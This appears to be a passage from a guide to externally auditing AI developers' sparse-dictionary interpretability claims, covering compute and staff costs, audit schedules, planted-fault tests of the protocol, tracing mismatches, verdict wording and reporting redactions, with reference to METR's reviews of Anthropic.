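At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the model takes about 8 minutes and the encoding about 23. The full reconstruction test runs the model five times and the encoding once on 10 million tokens, which takes about 11 H100-hours. Running the silent latents on 100 million tokens adds about 32 H100-hours.

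Memory is a bigger problem. In a 16-bit format, the dictionary takes 1.1 terabytes and the model at least another 200 gigabytes, which is more than two servers with eight H100s each can hold. The auditor can use a third server or load the dictionary in slices and add up their contributions. Slicing works for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries because each latent fires independently of the others. With a TopK dictionary, the auditor would first have to compare all the latents to find which ones fire.

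Retraining takes far more compute. The reference point is a 12-hour A100 run by Korznikov and colleagues, which trained a dictionary of 73,728 latents on activations from 500 million tokens. The activations came from a small model and have 2,304 numbers each. The middle column below scales the 12 hours in proportion to the number of weights in the dictionary. The last column instead counts operations and assumes the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed.

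| Dictionary, trained on 500 million tokens | A100-hours, scaled from the published run | A100-hours, from counting operations |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 latents | 38 | 7 |
| 1M | 610 | 115 |
| 34M | 19,400 | 3,700 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about five, probably because the published run ran the chip far below its full speed. An auditor should plan for the higher figure, since few people write well-optimised training code on a short visit. Larger dictionaries also need more text, and with ten times as much, the 34M dictionary would take 4 to 22 years to train on a single A100.

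These figures exclude the compute needed to run the model itself. Producing 500 million activations from halfway through the assumed model takes about 35 H100-hours. The auditor should do this once and store the activations, which fill about 8 terabytes, so that all seven dictionaries in the reduced protocol can share them. Training the seven dictionaries would then take at most about 265 A100-hours, or a day and a half on eight A100s.

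### Staff time and help from the developer

Human labor costs more than compute for every check except retraining. At an assumed 3 dollars per H100-hour, the reconstruction test costs about 33 dollars, while rating the random latents takes 67 hours of human work.

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A dictionary audit can be done with fewer interviews, but the developer has to get a model from 2024 running again, which could easily take its engineers a week.

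The table estimates the time and compute each check takes if the auditors already know the tools. Each estimate lists the auditors' days, the developer's days and GPU-hours, in that order. The GPU-hours are for A100s in the two rows on training and H100s in the others. Estimates marked with an asterisk are per feature.

| Check | Cost | Access needed | Error it catches | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
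| Match hashes and published activations | 1 / 5 / 1 | All files and a model that runs | Wrong or substituted files | These files produced the paper's results |
| Re-execute the developer's code | 1 / 2 / 11 | The developer's code and text | Typing errors, mixed-up versions | The code gives the published numbers |
| Recompute the scores | 3 / 1 / 43 | Reading and writing activations | Faulty code, scoring on training text | Explained variance, L0 and dead share are as published |
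| Rate random latents | 12 / 0 / 5 | Reading activations | Hand-picked examples | Most latents are interpretable, or latents beat neurons |
| Test a feature on four sets of inputs | 6* / 0.5* / 2* | Reading activations | Labels that are wrong or too broad | The feature has the claimed specificity or sensitivity |
| Train a probe | 1* / 0* / 1* | Reading activations | Information the latent misses | The latent is the best available detector |
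| Steer with matched controls | 3* / 0.5* / 2* | Writing activations during generation | Lucky examples, effects of any large disturbance | The latent controls the behaviour |
| Ablate the latent and its group | 2* / 0.5* / 1* | Writing activations | Latents the model doesn't rely on | The model needs the latent |
| Train three frozen baselines | 4 / 1 / 115 | Activations in bulk | Scores that partly random dictionaries also reach | A high score is evidence of learning |
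| Train four ordinary dictionaries | 4 / 1 / 150 | Activations in bulk | Latents that only one run finds | The dictionary is a complete list of features |

Half the checks in the table need only read access. If a developer refuses to let outsiders alter activations, an auditor can therefore still test its labels, but not its causal claims.

### A one-week audit

In a week, two auditors can test the scores, the share of interpretable latents and one causal claim. The developer sends the file hashes two weeks beforehand, and the auditors then write their test passages at home without showing them to anyone.

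| Day | Work | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Compare the hashes and published activations, and set up steering | The activations still disagree on Tuesday evening. End the audit and record every claim about the dictionary as not testable |
| Tuesday | Recompute the 1M dictionary's scores, and generate steering outputs overnight | Writing activations back unchanged alters the loss. Repair the code before any steering |
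| Wednesday | Rate 100 random live latents and 20 shuffled sets | Raters find a meaning in more than half of the shuffled sets. Discard the ratings |
| Thursday | Judge outputs from the code-error latent and its controls, and run the near misses | The latent does no better than its controls. Skip the comparison with prompting |
| Friday | Trace mismatches and write the verdicts | |

The ratings on Wednesday take two people a full day each, at four minutes a set. A week is too short to retrain anything or to measure sensitivity properly, so the auditor's report should list those checks as not attempted.

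### A two-month audit

Two auditors have 80 working days between them in eight weeks. The full list of checks with three named features takes about 61, which leaves 19 for testing the protocol, tracing mismatches and writing. A fourth feature would take 12 of those 19.

| Weeks | Work | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the files, re-execute, recompute the scores, store activations for training | The files don't match the paper |
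| 2–3 | Rate random latents while the seven comparison dictionaries train | A strictly frozen baseline achieves 80% of the full dictionary's lead on a score. Stop treating that score as evidence of learning |
| 4–5 | Run the four sets of inputs and a probe for each feature | A latent never fires on the prompts meant for ablation. Record that result and skip its ablation |
| 6–7 | Steer and ablate, then match latents between seeds | Controls work as well as the latent. Drop further steering tests of that feature |
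| 8 | Trace the remaining mismatches, write, and go through the developer's redactions | |

Retraining gives less decisive evidence about named features than steering does, but it has to start early because it takes time to run. It needs little of the auditors' attention, so they can work on the ratings in the meantime.

An auditor can safely stop a test once the remaining items can't change its verdict. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fails if fewer than 184 of 200 passages refer to the bridge, so the auditor can stop at the 17th passage that doesn't. If only half of the passages refer to the bridge, that happens after about 34 of them. Stopping because a result looks good so far raises the risk of a false positive. Someone who looks at the data five times and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

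Developers can also end checks early. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. Auditors should run the checks they most want to finish as soon as the files are confirmed, even if those checks are scheduled for later.

### Planting faults to test the protocol

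The probabilities behind a decisiveness ratio are guesses until somebody measures them. To measure them, a colleague who takes no part in the tests can mix damaged dictionaries with intact ones. The auditors know that some are damaged, but not which or how many. The 1M dictionary is convenient for this because a copy takes up only about 34 gigabytes. Chanin used similar controls and a dictionary known to be perfect to audit benchmarks.

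| Planted fault | Should fail | Would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder rows shuffled, so each latent adds another latent's direction | Explained variance, spliced loss, steering | L0, dead share, ratings of random latents |
| Random weights, with thresholds set to give the usual L0 | Explained variance, ratings of random latents | L0 |
| Decoder rows of two named latents swapped | Steering and ablation of those two | Every dictionary-wide score, specificity, sensitivity |
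| Labels of two named features swapped | Specificity, sensitivity, steering | Every dictionary-wide score |

Swapping just two rows is much harder to detect than shuffling them all. Two latents among a million barely affect explained variance, so an auditor who skips steering would miss the swap.

Suppose the colleague plants 20 damaged copies and 20 intact ones, and the auditors flag 18 of the damaged copies and one intact copy. They have caught 90% of the faults, with a 95% interval of 70% to 97%. Intact copies passed 95% of the time and damaged ones 10%, so the measured decisiveness ratio is 9.5. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 34. Even if the auditors had flagged all 20 damaged copies, their true catch rate could be as low as 84%.

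This ratio applies only to faults like the planted ones, and real faults may well be subtler. Nobody can plant a dictionary that scores well but misses a real model's concepts, because those concepts are unknown. To judge whether a dictionary captures them, the auditor still has to reason from artificial data and frozen baselines.

The colleague should keep every damaged copy out of the developer's storage and delete it afterwards, because a stray copy could cause the kind of mix-up the audit is meant to detect.

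### Tracing a mismatch

When the auditor's result falls outside the tolerance, the auditor can look for the cause in five places. For example, the developer might report that 2% of latents in the 1M dictionary are dead, while the auditor finds 5%.

1. *Materials.* The auditor compares the hashes again and repeats the match with the published activations. A wrong checkpoint would make every later step a waste of time.
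2. *Code.* Both sides run their scripts on the same 1,000 stored activations. The lists of latents that fire should agree, apart from a few borderline cases. If they don't, the two sides compare the calculation one stage at a time, starting with the rescaling.
3. *Inputs.* The auditor's script runs on the developer's text and finds 2.1% dead, so the difference lies in the text. The auditor had used English news, while the developer's text also contained computer code and other languages.
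4. *Chance.* Five separate samples of English news all give between 4.9% and 5.1%, so an unlucky sample isn't the explanation.
5. *The claim.* The auditor draws new text with the agreed mixture and gets 2.2%. The claim holds, and the original test used the wrong population. If the new text had also given 5%, the claim would have failed on new inputs.

The auditor should change one thing at a time and record each attempt. Setting a limit, such as two days per mismatch, also helps because a developer can keep proposing explanations to test.

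Tracing only the mismatches biases the audit in the developer's favor, because the auditor will correct the errors that hurt the developer and leave in the ones that helped it. The remedy is to also trace a few randomly chosen matching results just as thoroughly.

### Wording the verdicts

Four verdicts cover most outcomes. The examples are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
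| Reproduced as run | The developer's own code, files and inputs gave the published result | "The stored script gave 2.1% dead latents in the 1M dictionary." |
| Reproduced on new inputs | The auditor's code and inputs gave a result within the agreed tolerance | "On 10 million tokens written in 2026, the reconstruction explained more than 65% of the variance." |
| Not reproduced | An adequate test gave a result outside the tolerance, and tracing found no other cause | "Clamping latent 1013764 raised the error rate 15 points more than random directions did. The agreed minimum was 40." |
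| Not testable | A file was missing, the claim was too vague, or the sample was too small to decide | "The developer has no log of failed steering attempts, so the audit can't say how typical the published examples are." |

A claim can get more than one verdict. If a steering example works on the published prompt but fails on new ones, the auditor should report it as both "reproduced as run" and "not reproduced on new inputs". Each verdict should also name the dictionary, the kind of text and the strength of any intervention, because "steering was not reproduced" could refer to one latent or to the whole method. A verdict of "not reproduced" doesn't imply dishonesty, since a developer can report one lucky output in good faith.

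"Not testable" will probably be a common verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies seldom make structured claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Agreeing on a failure threshold with the developer beforehand avoids part of this problem. If a claim still can't be tested, the report should explain what would have made it testable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* separately assesses whether the information behind each major claim is adequate. This also suits dictionary audits, because a claim may be true even if the developer has supplied too little information for anyone to check it.

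### Reporting what the auditor can't show

METR's November 2026 report contains a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

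A dictionary audit could use a table like this one, again with invented entries:

| Evidence | Did the auditor see it? | What the public gets | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the 34M dictionary | Yes | "Above 65%" | The verdict on this score depends on it |
| Length of the activations, and the layer | Yes | Nothing | None, beyond identifying the files |
| Steering outputs for the code-error latent | Yes | Every output | The verdict on steering depends on them |
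| Log of failed steering attempts | Yes | "The log exists and is incomplete" | Weakens the published examples |
| New training run of the 1M dictionary | No, the developer cancelled it | The date and reason for the cancellation | No verdict on completeness at that size |

The last column should say which way the hidden evidence points, because readers will otherwise guess. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read METR's redactions as a hint that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the public one, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

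A short statement of the auditor's access and the developer's control over publication should come before the table. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide a good model in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They say that they worked only from the company's internal report, that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, that it made no redactions, and that their conclusions did not change during its review. The access agreement should also give the auditor the right METR had to disclose whether findings depend on redacted information, because this right is difficult to negotiate once there is something awkward to disclose.

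Redactions make a check weaker evidence for readers than for the auditor. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the auditor would report a pass whatever the files contained, then for that reader a false claim passes the recomputed-score check about 6.9% of the time instead of 2%, and the check's ratio falls from 49 to about 14.

Disclosing conflicts of interest helps a reader estimate that 5%. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed one team member's declined job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. The auditor can also publish the file hashes, the thresholds fixed in advance, the random seeds and the number of planted faults caught. None of these should reveal anything useful to a competitor.
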